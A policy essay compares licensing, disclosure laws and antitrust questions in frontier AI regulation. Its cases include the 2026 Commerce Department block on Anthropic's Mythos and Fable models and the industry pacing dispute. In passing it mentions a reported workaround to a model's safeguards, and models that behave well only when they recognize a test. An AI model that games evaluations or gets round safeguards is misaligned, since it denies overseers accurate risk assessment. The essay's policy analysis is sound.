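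A totalitarian world government could last much longer. It would have no foreign rivals to keep up with, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee and no freer country to compare with their own. Writing again on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that such a government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He argued that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could easily help bring about a totalitarian one. Nobody can test this forecast, and the 5% probably means little more than "too likely to ignore", but the argument about rivals doesn't depend on the number.

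One possible reply in Bostrom's paper is that global governance would need power only over the few disputes that could devastate civilization. But an institution strong enough to disarm a superpower against its will could force it to do almost anything else, whatever the institution's charter said. Bostrom also accepts that the hypothesis allows for one dominant country to provide this governance by imposing its will on the rest.

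The other reply is that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. This is more persuasive, since governments tend to seize new powers in emergencies. It is a good reason to design safeguards early but a weaker reason to install the cameras early, because the people who designed the safeguards may not control the cameras in a later emergency.

### Building defenses first

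A less drastic approach is to make the world harder to devastate. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which he first proposed in 2002, is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This could help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because a defense helps much more if it arrives before the weapon. For example, scientists might avoid research on enriching uranium with lasers and work on detecting disease outbreaks instead. Bostrom doubts this would be enough if destruction keeps its advantage over defense no matter how far technology advances.

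Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, has turned the principle into a political program. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) calls it d/acc. The "acc" is for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. What Buterin adds is a preference for defenses that don't rely on a central authority, and he describes four kinds:

- physical, such as infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail;
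- biological, such as air filters, cheap tests and vaccines that many countries can make;
- cyber, such as more secure phones and operating systems;
- informational, such as tools that help people spot scams and falsehoods.

Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), an update to the essay, responds directly to the freedom tag. Its main objection is that central institutions are often the source of the danger. Governments funded the kind of risky virus research that may have caused Covid, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Buterin also thinks that militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and that governments would exempt them from any safety rules.

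Distrust of central authority is common. Big Think presents d/acc as a framework for a society that no longer trusts its institutions. It cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, down from 73% in 1958. In each of nine small online polls that Buterin ran, most respondents preferred to delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone rather than let one company, government or international body have it first.

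Decentralized defense looks most promising against engineered pandemics. Clean air and good masks protect people from any airborne virus, and nobody has to identify the attacker in advance. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid. It disappears within two months because buildings filter their air and about 60% of people wear masks when a sensor detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is sound, since an epidemic shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. Decentralized defense would do much less against a nuclear bomb that anyone could build. Sturdier supply chains would save some of the survivors, but no comparable measure would protect a city from the explosion.

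Technology can also change incentives. Missile submarines made a first strike less attractive by making retaliation nearly certain, and cheap solar power gives people a selfish reason to burn less fuel. Often this isn't enough without an agreement. Buterin himself credits the recovery of the ozone layer to the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty. If a technology has a hidden danger that strikes the first time anyone uses it, there is no time to build a defense. Slowing risky research might help, but only if somebody suspected the danger beforehand.

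Superintelligent AI is the hardest case for d/acc. The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon to build all these defenses. He would first make people legally liable for damage AI causes, possibly including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that proved too weak, he would want a central way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, even though he is a leading advocate of decentralized defense. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. The approval would cover either every chip or none, so the three bodies couldn't shut down a chosen enemy or exempt a favored army. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

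## Licensing frontier models, compared with rules that only require disclosure

Licensing and disclosure rules would apply only to the few companies that train frontier models, whereas Bostrom's freedom tag would monitor everyone. Under licensing, an authority decides whether a company may release a model, while a disclosure rule leaves that decision to the company.

The best-known early case for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that released models are hard to make reliably safe, and that capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, a register of developers and a way to enforce compliance, such as licensing. At a minimum, developers would assess a model before release, let outsiders check the assessment,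 act on the results and monitor the model after release. Most later plans include some version of these standards.

### The steps of a license

Amodei's June 2026 proposal is a detailed recent example. Amodei's essay set out the idea, and Anthropic (2026) published the details as its *Advanced AI Framework*. The steps are roughly these:

1. Threshold. The rules cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year, because the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall.
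2. Notification. Instead of the advance notice that the 2023 executive order required, Anthropic relies on regular documents: a risk report every six months, and a system card (a public account of a model's abilities and test results) with each release that is significantly more capable or has weaker safeguards. Developers would also have 15 days to report a serious incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.
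3. Testing. The developer tests its models for the four risks that Amodei wants regulated (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research). An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company then reviews the results, with access to the unredacted reports and the most capable models, and publishes an opinion. Companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, so the government could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random.
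4. Decision. The agency can act on any of four grounds: the developer didn't complete the required reports, the evaluator was unqualified or not independent, the evaluator had too little time or access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.
5. Conditions. The agency can seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation. Other licensing systems also attach conditions to approval, such as selling only to vetted customers.
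6. Appeal. The developer can challenge a penalty or ban in court, under a faster procedure than usual.
7. Withdrawal. In extreme cases, the agency can have a model already in use restricted, though this can't work once the weights are public.

Strictly speaking, Anthropic's framework creates a veto rather than a license, because a developer may release a model unless the agency intervenes. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei wants to copy, must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. The evaluator's reviews under the framework are "regular" and don't have to precede each release, so a new model could reach the public before any outsider had examined it. Amodei's essay, which calls for mandatory third-party testing, is stricter in spirit than the framework meant to put it into practice.

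The draft bill that Anthropic later gave to some congressional offices looks narrower still. Neely (2026) reports in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that it would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon over the course of a year might not count as an "imminent" risk. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company shows what it would settle for when it circulates a bill.

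Amodei's November principles go much further than either text. As Stanton reports, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Amodei also suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model can help improve its successors. These rules would be closer to nuclear regulation, in which a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a further license to run it. Covering training and internal use makes sense if the main worry is loss of control or automated research, because a model can do that kind of harm without being sold. It also gives officials a say over a company's research, not just its products.

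### What a veto is worth to an official

The U.S. government has already blocked frontier models without an established procedure for doing so. On June 12, 2026, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5, which has advanced hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards for general use. The department issued the order under export control law. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic couldn't comply without shutting both models down for everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the company had 90 minutes' notice.

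The complaint came from Amazon, which makes its own models. It had told officials, including the Treasury secretary, about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other models on the market posed the same risk.

Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the remaining restrictions around the end of the month. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the workaround more than 99% of the time. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the block if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to the German broadcaster DW.

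Those conditions may all have been sensible, but Anthropic was in no position to refuse an unreasonable one. Suppose a blocked model would earn $20 million a day. If a court needs 90 days to overturn the block, the company loses $1.8 billion even if it is certain to win, so it has a financial reason to accept any demand that costs less than that. If the court needs ten days, the loss falls to $200 million. Delay also uses up a company's lead over competitors, which may be only about three months.

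An official could use this leverage to get a safer model or for an unrelated purpose. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a "supply-chain risk". According to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), the company calls that label retaliation for its refusal to relax limits on military uses of its models. There is no proof that the June order was connected to that dispute, but the suspicion is hard to dispel when the power to issue such an order has no fixed grounds.

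Discretion enters a licensing system at several points. Someone sets the threshold, decides who counts as a qualified evaluator, judges what a "significant" risk is, and chooses how quickly to deal with each application. Anthropic's framework suggests safeguards that legislators could combine:

- The agency would have to sue for a penalty or ban. In an emergency it might act at once, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
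- It could act only on the four listed grounds, and not on its own opinion of the risk.
- It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and could not favor or punish a developer for unrelated reasons.

Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have needed an assessment that found a significant risk, or a fault in the reports or the review, to act. Anthropic's complaint that rival models were just as risky would have been a legal defense. These protections are real, but they also prevent the agency from acting on a danger that its own scientists can see if the evaluators miss it.

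None of the three safeguards limits the government's existing export control powers. A new licensing law wouldn't repeal those powers, so an official who couldn't block a model through licensing could still use export controls, as the Commerce Department did in June. Anyone who supports licensing partly because it would replace improvised power with lawful procedure should want Congress to limit the older powers in the same bill.

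### Would American courts allow it?

A rule that requires permission before publication invites a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a well-drafted licensing law would probably survive. They expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Their main precedent is a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program whose author needed an export license to publish it. A district court treated the software as speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished code that only a machine reads, and weights are arguably code of that kind. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

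Even if model weights count as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to treat licensing as an administrative prior restraint, which can be lawful if the procedure protects the applicant. The Supreme Court took this approach to film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it required censors to go to court promptly and prove their case. Anthropic's suggestion that the agency should have to sue would therefore help licensing survive a First Amendment challenge and limit favoritism.

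Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend legally, because courts presume that a direct ban on publishing ideas is unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Mark and Scher think administrative law is a bigger obstacle to licensing. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency can't claim powers of great economic or political importance unless Congress has clearly granted them, so a president probably couldn't create a licensing system under existing statutes. Even if Congress acted, the agency would have to make its rules through procedures that may be too slow for AI. A threshold that takes two years to revise could be badly out of date by the time the revision takes effect. But those procedures, which include public notice and a right to comment, also help stop an agency from changing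 the rules to favor a friend.

### What the disclosure laws require

Disclosure rules are already law in several places. California's SB 53 was the first such state law in the US, and New York's RAISE Act largely follows it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply.

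| | Who must comply | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train models above 10^26 FLOP, with the fullest duties for those with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
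| RAISE, in force from January 2027 | Large developers, much as in California | Publish and follow a safety framework; answer to a new state office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models presumed to carry systemic risk, above 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce risks; under the code, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

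Illinois added SB 315 in 2026. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University, calls the three state laws a good first step.

The American fines are tiny for these companies. A firm with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, whereas a fine of 3% of its revenue would be $1.5 billion. The state laws rely much more on reputation than on fines. They also rely on employees who can report violations without losing their jobs, and on the risk that a company's published promises will count against it in court.

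Both American and European rules leave the central judgment, which risks are acceptable, to the developer. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework for an imaginary company, based mainly on the EU code, in which the company identifies risks, analyzes them and decides which are acceptable. New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of RAISE that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was removed in negotiations with the governor. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict or recall a model, so the EU combines disclosure with something like a veto.

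### A dangerous finding a week before launch

Suppose that a week before a company plans to release a model, its testers discover that a patient user can get serious help with making a pathogen despite the safeguards.

Under SB 53, the company has to follow its published safety framework. If the framework clearly forbids the release, going ahead would be a violation punishable by a fine of up to $1 million. But the company wrote the framework and may amend it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A bad test result isn't a reportable incident, because it involves no injury or theft. Regulators might first learn of the problem from the report that accompanies the launch, unless an employee tells them sooner.

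A true license would stop the launch if the authority knew about the finding, but it might well not know. An outside evaluator might have finished a month earlier and found nothing, so the company would already have its approval and only its own testers would know about the problem. Licensing therefore needs a duty to report late discoveries immediately. Anthropic's framework doesn't clearly contain one. Its list of reportable incidents covers theft, actual harm and certain kinds of deception by a model, and its 15-day deadline is longer than the week left before launch. If the company did report the finding, the agency could go to court, and the outcome would probably depend on how quickly a judge could hear the case.

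The choice shouldn't be left to the company, because it would bear only part of the damage if it is wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, that it would do $100 billion of damage, and that delay would cost the company $1 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so waiting is better for society. But if the company could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability is only $500 million, and it would do better to launch. Disclosure and lawsuits work well for harms a company can pay for, but much less well for catastrophes. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he insists that complying with AI legislation shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits.

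Officials have skewed incentives too, but theirs favor caution. The public will blame a regulator for a disaster it allowed, but hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost when it delays a model. If the chance of danger were 0.1% instead of 5%, the expected damage would be $100 million, well below the cost of waiting, but a cautious official might still withhold approval.

Another of Toner's objections to making release the main checkpoint is that companies are in such a hurry to launch that any test they must pass first is likely to be rushed. Toner would assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not they are about to be released. In this example, that could have revealed the danger weeks earlier, while there was still time to fix it. Regular assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which thieves may steal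 and staff may misuse.

### Can anyone rely on the reports?

Disclosure works only if the documents are accurate, and their accuracy has had one good test. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR, which had access to internal company data, concluded in November that the report had understated the acceleration. The error concerned one of the four risks that Anthropic itself wants the government to regulate, and the company publishes more than the law requires.

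Under the demanding standard in Anthropic's framework, such reports should let outsiders reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as they would with all of the company's information. The August report evidently fell short of this standard on acceleration. Amodei had conceded the underlying problem in a September essay, which Ball (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei wrote that the company's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

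Disclosure arguably worked, since outsiders found the mistake and published it. But METR found it by looking inside the company, which SB 53 doesn't require anyone to allow, and three months is a long time when a frontier lead may last no longer than that. The episode doesn't favor licensing either, because an agency that had relied on the August report to make its decision would also have been misled. Both licensing and disclosure depend on people with enough access to check what the company tells them, which is why the November principles would place evaluators inside each developer.

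### Is permission feasible, and is disclosure enough?

Kapoor and Narayanan argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). In their view, malicious developers would not apply for licenses, and governments would have to monitor data centers to catch them. That monitoring would have to become increasingly intrusive as training got cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that training Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, cost less than $1 million, using 384 chips for two months. They argued that a license could delay the spread of a given capability by a few years at most. It would also leave most people dependent on a handful of models, so that one security flaw could affect thousands of applications,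 and give large companies even more influence over policy.

The forecast about spread has held up well. If anything, it was too favorable to licensing, since open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months. But the argument concerns a fixed level of capability, and each new level still appears first at a few very large companies, which can't hide and have too much to lose to ignore the law. The June order showed that the government can stop a frontier model within hours, without surveillance of data centers, when an American company runs it on its own servers.

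Licensing can control when a new capability first becomes public, but not whether it eventually spreads, for instance through Chinese open-weight models. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety group FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market."

Amodei's case for going beyond disclosure is mainly about timing. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew quite what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have missed the worst risks and imposed pointless work. Anthropic had seen this with its own voluntary policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up nearly all of the effort. Disclosure was a way to gather evidence for better laws, and Amodei believes the evidence has now arrived, above all from a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software. Disclosure also can't stop a company from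 honestly reporting a danger and releasing the model anyway, and one such company is enough to put the public at risk.

This makes a persuasive case that someone needs the power to block a model, but a less persuasive one that anyone is ready to use that power well. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't yet exist, and would give developers six months after the law passes to hire an evaluator. The value of a license depends on the quality of the tests behind it. Tests for hacking ability are fairly convincing, because a model either breaks into a system or doesn't. Tests for loss of control are much weaker, since a model may behave well only because it recognizes the test. A sensible law might start with the power to block models for the dangers that evaluators can measure, and rely on disclosure and inspection for the rest until the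 tests improve.

Amodei's critics also suspect him of self-interest. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the plan a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driver's licenses. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replies that Anthropic's proposals exempt smaller competitors.

### Federal practice in late 2026

American federal policy falls between licensing and disclosure, and it is mostly voluntary. On June 2, 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Some developers already did something similar. Anthropic, for example, submits models to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute before release. When the Commerce Department shut down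 Fable and Mythos, Catenaa noted that the administration had said it would not impose a licensing regime. A company can therefore decline to have its model tested, but the government might still stop the model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

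On December 3, the companies and the administration agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

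The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. As far as the published terms show, the companies choose and pay the auditors, which Anthropic warns in its framework could lead to evaluator shopping. The accord covers six companies and leaves out others, such as Amazon. Still, an auditor who finds a serious problem will create a record that executives can't easily ignore, and the White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

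The new Congress could replace all this with a statute, but a president who opposes regulation could veto it. Steven Cohen of Columbia University, whom Stanton interviewed, expects a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may be willing to cooperate.

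## Whether safety rules entrench the leading AI companies

Sacks accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the industry it should restrain. Amodei gave his fullest answer in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Baker had heard secondhand that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker also described a vision in which Anthropic and the US government alone would decide who could use very powerful AI. Sacks added that Amodei was using fear to get strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

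The charge combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

1. Compliance costs weigh more on small firms than on large ones.
2. The leading companies write the rules, so the rules suit them.
3. When rivals cooperate on safety, they act as a cartel, a group of firms that agree to compete less.

Neither side is neutral. Baker invests for a living, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

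### What compliance costs a small firm

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year in tests, audits and legal advice. A firm with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 40% of it on compliance, while a firm with $5 billion would spend 0.4%. The smaller firm would probably have to close or sell itself to a larger one. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this argument without figures, saying that Anthropic has the staff to handle complicated rules and a ten-person startup does not.

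But most of the rules that Anthropic supports would not apply to a ten-person startup. The table shows what happens if the law exempts firms with less than $500 million in revenue, the threshold above which California's SB 53 imposes its fullest duties. The last row is roughly Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
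|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | none |
| $400 million | 5% | none |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $65 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The exemption spares the smallest firms completely, but the heaviest burden falls on firms just above the threshold, which gives a growing firm a reason to stay below it. At a 20% profit margin, a firm at the threshold would need another $100 million in revenue to earn back the $20 million. A law that added duties gradually would avoid most of this problem.

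Revenue is also a poor measure of size in AI, because investors may give a startup billions of dollars before it sells anything. Anthropic's framework avoids this problem by also covering firms that spend $1 billion on research and development. For such a firm, spending $20 million on compliance would take up at most 2% of the research budget, so compliance would rarely decide who can afford to compete at the frontier. Delay might matter more. Kahn reports that Sacks predicts "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". If a startup has enough cash for a year, a three-month wait uses up a quarter of it, while Google can rely on income from its other products.

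In a post on X, Amodei told Baker that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. He wrote that SB 53 completely exempts companies below the threshold. This slightly overstates the exemption, because some duties apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, though few small firms could afford to. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic wants tougher tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

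This answers the concern about startups well, but it doesn't cover Anthropic's closest rivals. If Anthropic already spends the $20 million voluntarily, a law requiring it would raise costs by $20 million for every other large developer but not for Anthropic. Karpf objects that Amodei wants the government to impose on the whole industry the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. The objection is fair, but $20 million is trivial for OpenAI or Google, and the public may need a rule that makes careless companies match a careful one. The benefit to Anthropic is a reason to examine such a rule closely, but not enough to reject it.

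### What happened after Europe's privacy law

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, too recently for good evidence about its effect on competition. Economists have studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, much more closely. It took effect in May 2018 and applied to firms of almost every size.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and similar tools used by more than 27,000 popular websites. Within a week of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, taking effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising.

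*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect among 4.1 million apps in Google's store. It estimates that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the arrival of new ones. Both studies rely heavily on before-and-after comparisons, so other changes at the time may explain part of the results. The second also counts apps rather than measuring the largest firms' market share.

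These results support the claim about costs, but mainly for laws without a generous exemption. They also suggest that exempt companies might still lose customers to larger competitors. In the first study, websites dropped small suppliers, perhaps because large ones seemed legally safer. A hospital might similarly prefer an AI model that has passed an official test to one from a startup that never had to take it.

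### Who writes the rules

Capture can also make rules too weak. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy such as lobbying, and ten influence over academic research. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. These fears are nearly the opposite of Sacks's, though 17 interviews can't show how often companies succeed in influencing policy.

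The lobbying record also suggests that leading AI companies prefer weak rules to strict ones. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 that would have required safety precautions for models costing over $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic first opposed it, then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs but that the company was not certain, which the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* calls a hedged statement of support. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million, to oppose candidates who favored strict AI rules.

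If large developers saw strict safety laws as an easy way to eliminate competitors, they would presumably have fought them less. But Sacks's charge is mainly about Anthropic, whose record is more mixed. By Amodei's account, the company objected that SB 1047's threshold was too low, whereas a company that wanted to burden small rivals would have favored a low threshold. Still, a company that resists a demanding bill and then supports a milder one has helped to shape the law.

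Companies' views also change when the government acts against them. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that in June, the month of the order against Anthropic's models, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. A company may want predictable rules simply because arbitrary ones are worse for it.

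Capture could also happen later, through the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside each developer. Karpf asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning $80,000 would have a strong reason to apply for one. If the industry paid evaluators well, they would depend on the companies they judged. Karpf compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

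METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report shows that an evaluator with inside access can still disagree with the company it evaluates, but METR had that access only because Anthropic allowed it. Karpf points out that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent work inside banks because the government requires it. But Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, so the two agree more than the tone of Karpf's essay suggests. They differ over how much influence the industry should keep. Amodei supports a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body like FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency. The firms FINRA oversees also fund it, the kind of arrangement Karpf distrusts.

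### Critics who want more regulation, and critics who want less

Progressive critics and supporters of stronger antitrust law mostly want public officials to regulate AI companies more firmly. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* argues that AI agents could concentrate both market and political power in a few companies. Karpf cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold the industry liable for harm.

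Sacks thinks any agency regulating AI would hold back American companies while China avoided the same constraints. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite all the rules they must follow, and that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labeling data and AI-generated content. Neither comparison is strong evidence against Sacks. Restaurants are cheap to open, so they can survive burdens that might matter in a harder business, and China's labeling rules do little about biological weapons or loss of control.

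Evidence that companies influence the rules is therefore a reason for a more independent agency if one is possible, and for no agency if it isn't. Those who favor no agency also have to explain what else would keep the companies from risking catastrophes whose damage they could never pay for.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing

The third claim concerns agreements between rivals to slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause its frontier development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that such an agreement might be illegal no matter how good its purpose. In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging intense competitive pressure against slowing down alone, and asked the government to support an international effort.

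On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent the time on alignment. He wrote that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.

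Three days later, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers to entry to protect them from challengers. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs treat the essay and the public replies as part of that agreement, and say the coordination had begun to take shape by July. They don't object to a company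 slowing down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or an agency for rules (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

The companies had meanwhile asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360 reported that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In October, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

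### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including deals between rivals to produce less. A joint pause by AI companies closely resembles such a deal. Felstead adds that even if a court weighed the benefits and harms, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

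The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the slowdown. If each decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge in court. If each separately hires the same auditor to test models and trigger pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one firm's failed test can still halt work at another. A formal pact carries the most risk. Notification, verification and penalties make it more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that it exists.

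AI companies could profit from an agreement to slow down, even if their executives sincerely fear a disaster and want to prevent it. Suppose three companies each spend $10 billion a year training new models, and each would keep its customers if all three worked at half the pace. Agreeing to do so would save each company $5 billion a year, while customers would wait longer for better models.

Amodei replies that pacing would hurt the frontier companies' business, because it would restrain only the best models and let others catch up. This is partly right. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some scale and gains 3 points a month, while a challenger scores 90 and gains 2. The challenger would fall further behind without a limit, but would catch up in ten months if a limit held the leader to 1 point a month.

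But a newcomer that starts at 90 and gains 5 points a month would overtake the leader after five months if there were no limit. With a limit, it would draw level in two and a half months and then have to slow down too. This kind of pacing therefore helps challengers catch up but protects leaders from being overtaken, which may matter a lot to the leading company.

The cartel claim is plausible enough that the companies shouldn't set the terms themselves, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake. Society accepts less output in many industries for the sake of safety, and a legislature or regulator usually makes that choice.

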